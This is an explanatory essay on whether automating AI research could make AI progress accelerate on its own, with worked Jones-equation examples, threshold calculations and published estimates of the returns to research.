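# Whether automating AI research would quickly shorten the remaining path to AGI

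## The question and the inputs to AI progress

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Forecasts of its arrival range from a few years to many decades, and much of that range has little to do with what AI systems can do now. Two forecasters can accept the same test results and still give dates decades apart, because one expects AI to take over AI research and speed it up enormously while the other expects a modest speedup.

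Two groups have disagreed about this in public since April 2025, when the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They later set out their positions together in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the magazine Asterisk. The forecasters expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual, year-on-year growth like that from earlier technologies. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the forecasters call the prospect of AI improving itself their biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. Gabriel Weinberg, who belongs to neither group, came to much the same conclusion in *Is runaway AI coming in years or decades?*

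### Good's argument

The idea dates back to at least 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's collection of quotations from the paper. That forecast was wrong, but his argument does not depend on the date.

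Good's argument does not justify the word "unquestionably". A machine that can design a better machine may make it only slightly better, and the next improvement may be harder to find because the easy ones have already been found. Good's conclusion requires the designers to improve at least as fast as the design work gets harder, and he did not defend that premise.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument and named this premise the proportionality thesis. It holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers listed ways it might fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems may not be better designers. Returns may also diminish, so that a 10 per cent gain in one generation yields 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine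 would then design a better one, as Good supposed, but the gains, including the first 10 per cent, would total only about 21 per cent.

David Thorstad, another philosopher, replied that Chalmers had supported the thesis only briefly. The Global Priorities Institute's summary of Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* uses the example of computer hardware. The best circuits went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million, but computers did not become 33 million times more intelligent. This is a fair warning against assuming proportionality. It is a weaker answer to Good, because he was describing what happens when the designers themselves get smarter, and humans designed the circuits throughout those fifty years.

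Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated the missing premise as a question of how much extra ability a system gains by using its ability to improve itself. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, at Chicago in 1942, where each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. If the average had been slightly below 1, the count would have levelled off, even though neutrons would still have been releasing other neutrons. Yudkowsky sketched three outcomes: a "fizzle", in which millions of artificial geniuses accomplish little more than one; a "combustion", in which economic growth quickens gradually; and an "explosion", in which a system improves itself rapidly without waiting for new chip factories. The reactor is only an analogy, but it shows that a feedback loop can exist and still die away. Economists now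 use similar terms to state when feedback in AI research would sustain itself.

### What produces a better model

AI companies need much more than thought to make progress, though Good wrote as though design required nothing else. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates the factors that make a model capable from those that improve the methods.

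A model's capability depends on training compute, algorithms and data. Training compute is the computation a company uses to train a model it will deploy, and it has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Algorithms include the structure of the network, the training procedure and the code that keeps the chips busy. Researchers measure progress in algorithms as algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. For example, according to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training time for matching GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026.

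Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a company that doubles both has four times the effective compute, whichever it doubles first. This is a simplification, because some methods help large models more than small ones.

Data covers the text, code and practice problems a model learns from. The line between data and algorithms is blurry. Better filtering of web text, for instance, is counted in the statistics as algorithmic progress, and Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge's view that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data.

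Better algorithms come in turn from researchers' labour and from experiments. Experiment compute is the computation used to test research ideas before or alongside the main training runs. Inference compute is the computation used to run trained models, whether they serve customers or add to the research labour. Inference was probably a small part of the research budget before coding agents, which are programs that write and run code on their own. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months.

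In the feedback loop that matters here, better algorithms produce a more capable model, which then helps to find better algorithms. The model adds labour but no chips. More chips come through a slower loop, in which better models bring in revenue and investment that the company uses to buy hardware. One of the main disputes is how far plentiful AI labour can make up for scarce chips.

### One research cycle

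In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) divide AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. A company then has to apply a successful result to a full-sized model. Suppose a researcher suspects that models would learn more from the same text if they were trained on easy documents before hard ones.

Someone first has to think of the idea and choose it over a dozen others, since no company has enough chips to test everything. Then someone has to write the code, which involves changing the training program, sorting the documents by difficulty and fixing the bugs.

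For the experiment, the team trains several small models, some on sorted documents and some on unsorted ones. The team may have to spread the work over many machines and watch for failures. The training time depends on the chips, however fast the code was written.

Next, the researcher must interpret the result. If the models trained on sorted documents score slightly higher, the difference may be due to chance, or the new code may have accidentally changed something else. The researcher then decides whether to drop the idea, repeat the test or go on, and a wrong decision can waste the work that follows.

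Scaling up means repeating the test on larger and larger models, at rising cost, because results from small models are an imperfect guide to large ones. A gain at small size can vanish at large size, or it can grow. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Hans Gundlach and others that progress in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text, has multiplied efficiency by 2.5 a year at the frontier but by only 1.5 a year at small scale.

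Finally, the company includes the change, along with many others, in the training run for its next model. Large runs are delicate, and Chan and colleagues describe monitoring that relies on rules of thumb and improvised interventions. The better model can help with the next round of research only after the run ends. Software that runs existing models more efficiently is an exception, because it gives the company more AI labour immediately, without a new training run.

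### Code share, uplift and acceleration

Public claims about AI speeding up AI research often mix four quantities. The easiest to count is the share of code that AI writes. Salvaggio's sceptical *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites Anthropic's own account that its model Claude wrote 80 per cent of the company's merged code. But the share would also be 80 per cent if engineers wrote as much as before and AI added four lines for each of theirs, whether the extra lines were valuable or padding.

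Uplift is how much more a person or team gets done with AI than without it. In a survey for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at roughly fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues think that figure is very likely too high. Even an accurate figure for engineers would overstate the gain in research output, because human labour is only one input to research.

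Acceleration of progress is the rate at which capabilities improve, divided by an earlier reference rate. It can be much smaller than uplift. For example, a research cycle might take ten days, with three spent coding and seven spent running the experiment and reading the results. An AI that makes coding four times as fast shortens the cycle to 7.75 days, so the team completes about 29 per cent more cycles a year. The team could gain more by running more experiments in parallel if it had enough chips. Causes other than AI assistance, such as a larger budget, can also accelerate progress. The evaluation organisation METR estimates that Anthropic's recent pace was about double its earlier one, and attributes most of the change, with substantial uncertainty, to AI assistance.

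Self-sustaining acceleration is a much stronger claim. It means that progress keeps speeding up even if human labour, chips and other outside inputs stop growing. A laboratory that doubles its pace once and then stays there has accelerated, but its acceleration is not self-sustaining. In a rough calculation from September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback from AI progress to further progress was still too weak to sustain acceleration, but was getting stronger.

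Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, that several leading laboratories report that AI writes most of their code. They find it unclear how much this speeds up progress, because no laboratory systematically reports how far its model improvements trace back to ideas that came from AI.

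### Three meanings of "recursive self-improvement"

The subject is usually called "recursive self-improvement", but people use the term differently. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects some sixty years of terms for the subject, most of which nobody reused. In a METR research note, Cunningham and the economist Parker Whitfill sort current uses of "recursive self-improvement" into three groups. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk apply it to any feedback from a model's capabilities to better models. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Nathan Lambert, who works on language models, reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.

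In his newsletter, Clark distinguishes a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system autonomously builds its successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI laboratories' productivity gains compound. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and found that terms such as "self-refine" and "self-evolve" also cover very different ambitions, from a model revising its own answer to AI conducting AI research.

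Two people can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun and both be right, because they use the term differently. Sarma and colleagues report that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. The process is therefore under way as Karpathy and Musk use the term, but not as Favaro and Clark use it.

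Full autonomy would not determine the speed of progress either. A laboratory with no human researchers could still slow down if new ideas became hard enough to find. Feedback might also become strong enough to sustain an acceleration while people still did some of the work. For these reasons, Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term and ask only whether acceleration would sustain itself.

### The two positions

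On the fast view, automating AI research determines when AGI arrives. The AI Futures Project expects a self-improvement loop to begin within two to ten years. Once AI systems can do the work of researchers, a company can run many of them at high speed around the clock, and each improvement they find makes the next AI researchers better or cheaper to run. Progress stays continuous but accelerates sharply. According to Weinberg, *AI 2027* predicts a speed-up of about 25-fold, which would fit two years of work into a month. Some on this side expect a less abrupt change. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, whom Salvaggio quotes, predicted in November 2026 that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of months, and the best experts in every field by 2030 or earlier.

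On the slow view, AI research is already partly automated and will become more so gradually, without a sudden acceleration. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that unbounded speed-ups in methods are possible, but they think a gradual increase in automation is more likely, and note that AI development has relied heavily on AI for some time. Others who expect a modest gain point to steps of research that automated labour does not shorten: experiments need chips, large training runs take time, and someone must still judge which results to trust. They also expect discoveries to get harder. Salvaggio questions how broad the gains would be, since models improve fastest on tasks whose answers a program can check, and much cognitive work is not like that. Someone who takes the slow view can accept that AI writes most of a laboratory's code, and even that progress has sped up, and still expect AGI to be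 decades away.

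## When the feedback loop sustains itself

Good assumed that the designers of AI would improve at least as fast as the design work got harder. Economists can write that assumption as an inequality, using an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe research in general. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI. The equation gives a threshold for self-sustaining acceleration and the speed of that acceleration, which is quite low just above the threshold.

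### The Jones equation

In its usual form the equation is:

new ideas per year = L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, which here means algorithmic efficiency. "New ideas per year" is the yearly rise in A, and L is research labour. (A constant in front would set the units, but it does not affect the argument.)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much a research field gains from having more people working at the same time. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would produce twice as many ideas. Researchers duplicate one another's work, which lowers λ. At λ = 0.5, doubling the output takes four times as many researchers.

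The other exponent contains β (beta), which measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, a team of fixed size would raise efficiency by the same percentage every year, but if β is above 0, its percentage gain shrinks as A rises because the team has already made the easy improvements. At β = 0.5, each doubling of A takes the team about 41 per cent longer than the one before.

A company can make up for this by hiring. If β = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, it must multiply its number of researchers by 1.78 each time A doubles to keep its pace. If λ is 0.4, it must multiply them by 2.38. This multiplier depends only on the ratio λ/β, which economists call r, or the returns to research. When research effort grows steadily, r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. It is 1.2 in the first case and 0.8 in the second.

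### When AI supplies the labour

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and that the amount of AI labour is proportional to A. Each doubling of efficiency then lets the same chips do the work of twice as many researchers. Putting A in the place of L gives:

new ideas per year = A^λ × A^(1−β) = A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, A^(λ−β), which rises with A if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r exceeds 1. In the hiring example, when λ = 0.6, the company needs 1.78 times the labour to keep its pace after a doubling. The doubling supplies twice the labour, so the next one comes sooner. When λ = 0.4, the company needs 2.38 times the labour but gets only twice as much, so it slows down.

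With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the last. If the first takes 6 months, the second takes 5.6. After two years the company has had 4.5 doublings, compared with 4 at a steady pace. The shrinking doubling times add up to about 7.5 years, at which point the formula gives infinite efficiency. The table compares this case with three others, all with a first doubling of six months.

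| λ | β | r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 7% longer | 7.0 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | the same | 5.0 years |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 3.7 years |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 29% shorter | 1.7 years |

So crossing the threshold does not by itself make progress fast. The pace depends on the gap between λ and β as well as their ratio. With λ = 0.06 and β = 0.05, r would still be 1.2, but the explosion would be 72 years away.

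The 7.5 years is not a forecast either, since no algorithm can be infinitely efficient. A year before the end of that period, efficiency would have risen more than 500 million times, and doublings would take a little over three weeks. If software reaches its limits before then, the fastest phase of growth won't happen.

Below the threshold, growth slows gradually. With λ = 0.4, the company still achieves a thousandfold gain in seven years. After two years it has had 3.6 doublings (a 12-fold gain), compared with 4.5 (a 23-fold gain) in the accelerating case. Published estimates of the current rate of algorithmic progress range from threefold to tenfold a year, so an observer could easily fail to tell the two cases apart for the first few years.

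### The condition for the whole loop

The worked example has AI doing all the research and AI labour rising one for one with efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues drop both simplifications and state the condition in elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 per cent. Acceleration sustains itself if:

(direct effect of A on new ideas) + (effect of capability on new ideas × effect of A on capability) > 1

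The direct effect is 1−β in the Jones equation. The product is the strength of the loop from algorithms to capability and back. Its two effects are multiplied because the second acts on the result of the first. In the worked example, the direct effect and the product add up to 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.1, or 0.9 with the lower λ.

If the sum is below 1, the growth rate falls as algorithms improve, and progress fades unless people add more labour or chips. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential at a constant rate. If it is above 1, each advance raises the growth rate, and progress keeps accelerating even with all outside inputs held constant.

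The sum may rise over time as models learn to do more of the research. It may also fall, and Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" because AI will help with some parts of model development more than others. For instance, if the code that drives the chips already runs at half its maximum speed, AI can at most double it. Or suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI cut that process's compute to zero, overall efficiency would only double. A laboratory could therefore pass the threshold for a while and then drop back below it.

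### Delays, and more than one laboratory

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) treats this as a stability problem, asking whether a small extra improvement in AI leads to a larger or smaller one in the next development cycle, much as Yudkowsky asked how many new neutrons each neutron releases. His "reproduction number" is the gain in research productivity that a better model could bring, multiplied by the fraction of that gain that survives testing, review and deployment, and divided by the rate at which further research gets harder. When this number is above 1, small improvements grow from cycle to cycle.

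This does not change the basic condition. In the worked example, the gain is λ and the rate of hardening is β, so the reproduction number is r. Burtsev notes that Cunningham and colleagues independently arrived at a closely related threshold.

He does add the wait for a finished model, which the worked example ignores. The delay doesn't affect whether the loop sustains itself, but it limits how fast an acceleration can build up. However much research a laboratory does, an extra improvement cannot grow at a rate faster than the natural logarithm of the reproduction number divided by the delay. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a delay of six months, the improvement takes at least 1.9 years to double. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, the research organisation Forethought puts the time to train a new leading model at about three months, which would reduce the minimum doubling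 time to just under a year.

A fixed delay also prevents efficiency from reaching infinity at a finite date, because each month's progress depends on models that the company finished months earlier. Efficiency can still grow faster than exponentially while remaining finite. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), calls this an important but neglected kind of growth. He finds that growth towards infinity at a finite date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest.

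Burtsev's treatment of several laboratories changes the condition for a self-sustaining loop. Laboratories learn from each other's publications, hire each other's staff and use each other's models. Suppose an extra improvement at either of two laboratories produces a further improvement 0.7 times as large in its own next cycle and one 0.4 times as large at the other. Each laboratory alone is below the threshold of 1, but the two together have a reproduction number of 1.1. A test of one company can therefore miss an acceleration of the whole industry.

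### The 15 per cent threshold

To put numbers on the condition, Cunningham and colleagues combine researchers, experiment compute and the inference compute used for research into one quantity, research effort. The condition then becomes a product of three factors:

return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from algorithms > 1

When progress is steady, the return to research, r, equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Anson Ho and others estimated in 2024 that pretraining efficiency triples every year. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort also tripled each year, because the staff of leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. The two growth rates are then equal, so r is about 1.

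The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Across models, doubling training compute goes with a rise of about 4.5 ECI points, and the paper assumes the same rise for doubling algorithmic efficiency. In the formula's units, the factor that converts efficiency gains to ECI points is 6.5.

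If two of the factors are 1 and 6.5, the third must exceed 1/6.5, or 0.15, so one more ECI point must raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Doubling efficiency yields 4.5 points, which at 15 per cent a point roughly doubles research effort. If r is 1, that is just enough to produce the next doubling in the same time. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores one point above Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive.

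The estimate of how much uplift each point actually brings is much rougher. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent, Claude Code. Studies from that time had not clearly shown any uplift, and one found that AI slowed engineers down, so the calculation starts from a multiplier of one. It ends at the fourfold uplift from Anthropic's staff survey. A rise from one to four over 16 points is a compound increase of about 9 per cent a point. On these numbers, the loop would have to be about 1.8 times as strong to sustain itself.

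Small changes in the assumptions can overturn this result. The 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think each point has become more valuable as models improved. If the entire fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the same calculation would give 17 per cent, which is above the threshold. The calculation also combines figures for different models, since the survey was about Mythos Preview and the 16 points are the distance to another model.

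The threshold falls as r rises. Ho estimated in 2026 that efficiency rises tenfold a year when all stages of training are counted, compared with threefold for pretraining alone. With the tenfold figure, r is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7 per cent, so a return of 9 per cent would sustain the loop. But research effort may have grown more than threefold a year since laboratories began to spend heavily on coding agents. If it grew fivefold a year while efficiency tripled, the threshold would be about 23 per cent.

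The calibration also treats better algorithms as equivalent to more training compute, although some methods mainly help large models. In the extreme case, new methods would help only companies with enough compute to exploit them, and on a fixed stock of chips capability would eventually stall whatever the AI researchers discovered. Cunningham and colleagues point out that existing methods may favor large models partly because laboratories' training runs kept growing, which gave them good reason to develop methods that suit large runs. With a fixed stock of chips, they might find methods that suit small runs.

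The calibration also leaves out software that makes existing models cheaper to run. Its effect adds to that of the main loop and could push the total over the threshold. The only evidence Cunningham and colleagues cite on this suggests the effect is weak at present. METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements at first, but their gains nearly stopped once they had spent a few thousand dollars, while human contributors kept finding more. The agents' results come from a single run on one task, so they are weak evidence about research in general.

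### Naam's weaker loop

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) concludes that the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself. He credits the model behind his chart of the loop's strength to Cunningham and colleagues, but their own numbers imply a shortfall of only a factor of 1.8. The estimates therefore differ because Naam put different numbers into the formula.

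Most of it seems to depend on how much a faster engineer adds to research. The 9 per cent figure comes from treating a fourfold uplift among staff as a fourfold increase in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this is too generous but do not correct for it. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour has a weight of one third, a fourfold uplift raises research effort only about 1.6-fold. Each ECI point is then worth 3 per cent, and the loop is about five times too weak to sustain itself.

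If the uplift is really twofold, the top of the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey, the loop is almost eleven times too weak. These two corrections give very nearly Naam's range. Other combinations would too, since the three factors multiply and a lower r has the same effect as a lower uplift.

Naam's evidence about research output fits the lower figures. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he reports that, per researcher, OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. The experiment count may understate the gain because it ignores whether researchers chose better experiments, but it still measures research output more directly than engineers' impressions of their own speed do.

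The weight of one third is uncertain. It is valid if companies divide their money sensibly between staff and chips, but it reflects the division at the time of the estimate, which could change a good deal as AI takes over more of the work. Even so, a correction of this kind is clearly necessary, and Naam's range is probably a better guide than 9 per cent to the average strength of the loop since early 2025. If the loop has been getting stronger, neither figure gives its strength today.

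Naam also objects to the Jones equation itself. In the equation, doubling the labour always multiplies the flow of ideas by the same factor. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* includes an illustrative model in which twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. According to Naam, in a 2026 paper by Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others, each doubling of research labour multiplies the rate of software improvement by about 2.6, which corresponds to a λ of about 1.4.

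Naam got a much flatter curve from experiments with teams of AI agents. On hard problems, going from 100 agents to 1,000 helped at most about as much as going from 10 to 100. If research as a whole worked like this, λ would shrink towards zero as the number of agents grew. Any β above zero would then eventually outweigh it, and the acceleration would end.

This would be a serious problem for the fast view, but the experiments test only part of it. They put many agents on one problem, whereas a laboratory has hundreds of separate questions to investigate, and Naam accepts that output on independent jobs can grow in proportion to the number of agents. Agents also become more capable over time, and newer ones may solve problems on which any number of the old ones were stuck.

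The 9 per cent figure comes from a period when people still did much of the research. In *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, Forethought estimates a probability of about 50 per cent that, once AI does all of the research, better software alone would sustain an acceleration. Many writers call this a software intelligence explosion if it happens on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Naam's view of the loop today is compatible with Forethought's estimate, which applies only after full automation.

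### Acceleration with growing inputs

Faster AI progress does not by itself show that the feedback loop sustains itself, because inputs to AI research are also growing fast. METR attributed most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI, but the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the change, as Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. If they are right, the speed-up is real but would fade once spending stopped growing.

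In *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), Peter Sunehag of Google DeepMind proposes a test that avoids this confusion. A process counts as recursive self-improvement only if each system helps produce a successor that can make comparable further improvements with less work. On a fixed stock of chips, using less computation for each improvement means making improvements faster, so his test comes close to the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. Progress can still speed up from year to year without passing the test if the total amount of work grows fast enough. GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, recorded 7.38 billion code changes in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier.

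Garicano and Imas also estimated a model of the feedback loop. The economist Noah Smith reports in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that they concluded ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. In the Jones equation, this means β is above zero. But β is 0.5 in every row of the table above, and progress still accelerates in two of them. Harder ideas rule out a self-sustaining acceleration only if the difficulty grows faster than the extra AI labour can make up for.

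## How quickly research returns diminish

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, the same ratio used for the 15 per cent threshold. This ratio equals λ/β only if progress has been steady, because L^λ and A^β then grow at the same rate. For example, if a field's efficiency doubles every 9 months and its workforce every 12.6 months, r is 1.4.

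The ratio already accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, because it includes λ. The ratio would be too high for AI researchers if thousands of copies of one model duplicated more work than people do. Forecasters need a separate value of λ only to work out how quickly progress would speed up or slow down. Davidson and Houlden (2025) use 0.6 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* and say they know of no good evidence for that value.

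### Estimates from software and other industries

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) call the simple ratio the naive method and treat it as a rough guide, partly because progress is often uneven. The open-source chess program Stockfish, one of their cases, improved gradually between 2013 and 2024 except for a jump in 2020, when its developers added neural networks. A ratio calculated over a few years therefore depends heavily on which years you pick. Their alternatives are a regression and two statistical models that allow for random fluctuations and jumps. One of these models also starts from a plausible range for each parameter, which helps when a field has few data points.

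Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports Epoch AI's central estimates of r from this work. They are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimisation method), 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Davidson and Houlden consider the image recognition data the best of these, but its 90 per cent range runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so the true value could easily be above or below 1.

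The standard comparison with other industries is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two other economists. They found that doubling the density of computer chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The workforce therefore doubled about four times while density doubled some twenty times, so r for chips is about 5. Forethought cites similar values of about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022. Although chips are the best-known example of ideas getting harder to find, they have one of the highest values of r.

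For the economy as a whole, r is below 1, because research effort has grown faster than income per person. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the OECD, Clancy found considerable consensus about what the data show, despite intense debate. Software research has so far been unusually productive, but it may become more like research in other fields as software matures.

### Adjusting the estimates for AI research

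An estimate for image recognition needs adjusting before it can describe AI systems that improve AI systems on a fixed stock of chips. Forethought put r at roughly 1 to 4 after allowing for gains that the efficiency figures miss, then cut this to 0.5 to 2 because compute would no longer be growing. Davidson and Houlden made the adjustments one at a time:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point, from image recognition | 1.4 |
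| Efficient training also yields more capable models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and other gains after pretraining | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No larger hardware for which to invent new methods | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen by 2030 as software matures | 1.2 |

The adjustments nearly triple the estimate and then cut the result by 70 per cent, so the final figure depends more on them than on the original data. The increase from 1.4 to 2.8 assumes that doubling training efficiency is as useful as doubling the number of AI researchers twice. Small machine-learning experiments suggest 1.7 doublings instead of two, which would make the final figure 1.02, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5, which would make it 1.5. If doubling training efficiency were only as useful as doubling the number of researchers once, the final figure would be 0.6.

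How much to cut r to account for experiment compute is also a judgement. Davidson and Houlden cut it by only a quarter because they think the most important experiments are about as large as a leading training run, and growing compute has not let laboratories run more of those. If smaller experiments matter as much, the cut should be larger. Their model gives labour and compute equal weight in research, and halving r at this point would lower the final estimate to 0.8.

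They give a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r and a probability of about 60 per cent that progress would accelerate at first. That seems a fair summary of the uncertainty, but a median of 1.2 is very weak evidence that r exceeds 1.

### How fast algorithms improve

Estimates of how fast efficiency grows also differ. The table shows five that Cunningham and colleagues collected, with the value of r each implies under their assumption that research effort triples every year.

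| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, leading models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, Ho and others (2024) | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages, Whitfill and others (2025) | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages, Ho (2026) | 10-fold | 2.1 |

The 2024 estimate has a wide margin of error. Forethought gives its 95 per cent interval as a doubling every 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year.

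An estimate for all stages of training is more relevant to the feedback loop than one for pretraining alone, because AI researchers would work on every stage. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that nobody outside the laboratories has a good idea of how much compute went into models released since 2024. If a company used more compute than outsiders think, they will credit its algorithms with gains that came from the extra compute.

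Some higher figures measure other things. An informal analysis cited by Forethought found that the cost of running a language model of a given quality has halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021. That tenfold yearly fall partly reflects cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Davidson and Houlden assume that software doubles every three months, or 16-fold a year. They measure software by the number of AI researchers it is worth, so their figure includes the benefit of more capable models and is not comparable with those in the table.

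### Gains that grow with scale

Much of the measured progress may depend on growth in compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of the 22,000-fold gain in pretraining efficiency that Ho and others had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They took a small modern language model, replaced its components with older versions and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same prediction error. Most components made less than a twofold difference.

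They also compared the modern model with an LSTM, the standard type of network before the Transformer, which is the design behind today's language models. All the changes together made training 7.9 times as efficient, although multiplying the individual gains would have predicted 21.7 times. Improvements they did not test add less than another tenfold. Training efficiency for small models therefore rose less than 100-fold over eleven years, or at most about 1.5-fold a year.

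Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain when they trained Transformers and LSTMs at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. At 2017 training budgets, the Transformer's advantage was about 77-fold. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text, published in 2022, also helps more as scale grows. The team could reconstruct a 3,360-fold gain in total, well short of 22,000-fold. Measured on a logarithmic scale, the two innovations account for 88 per cent of that gain.

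If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM widens with every increase in compute, measured efficiency rises as training budgets grow, even if nobody invents anything. Those budgets grew about fourfold a year over this period. The measured gains for the same years will be rapid if the baseline is the LSTM, but may be almost zero if it is an early Transformer.

If compute stopped growing, the advantage would stop widening, and all further gains would have to come from new methods. At the small-model rate of 1.5-fold a year, r would be about 0.4, far below the threshold. That estimate is probably too pessimistic for a leading laboratory. It would still have enough chips for very large models, so it could benefit from new methods that work best at that size, or it could look for methods that suit smaller runs.

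The finding that small models gained much less than leading ones is better supported than the 88 per cent figure. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so the team had to extrapolate to the budgets of 2023. The total excludes better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens because estimates of their effects were too uncertain. The team also studied only pretraining, so the results provide little evidence about the later stages of training.

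### Data, compute and the number of researchers

The simple ratio attributes all progress to whatever effort the estimator counts. If Beren Millidge is right that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, spending on text and practice problems produced some of that progress, and r for researchers alone is lower. Cunningham and colleagues expect better filtering of web text to be a one-time gain, but they think AI could help produce the data for later training stages. Ho and others argued in 2024 that most new algorithms make better use of existing data. If so, a shortage of data need not hold progress back.

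Estimates that count only people as research input have a similar problem with compute. Researchers could run more experiments each year because they had more chips, but the resulting discoveries are counted in the ratio as the output of the researchers alone.

Counting researchers too narrowly can push r in the other direction. Language models use residual connections, which let signals skip layers of a network, but a count of people who work on language models misses the computer vision researchers who invented these connections. Erdil and colleagues point out that in a new field a narrow count often grows much faster than a broad one, because it starts from a lower base. Suppose efficiency triples every year, the staff of the leading laboratories also triples, and the wider field grows by half. Then r is 1 on the narrow count and 2.7 on the broad one.

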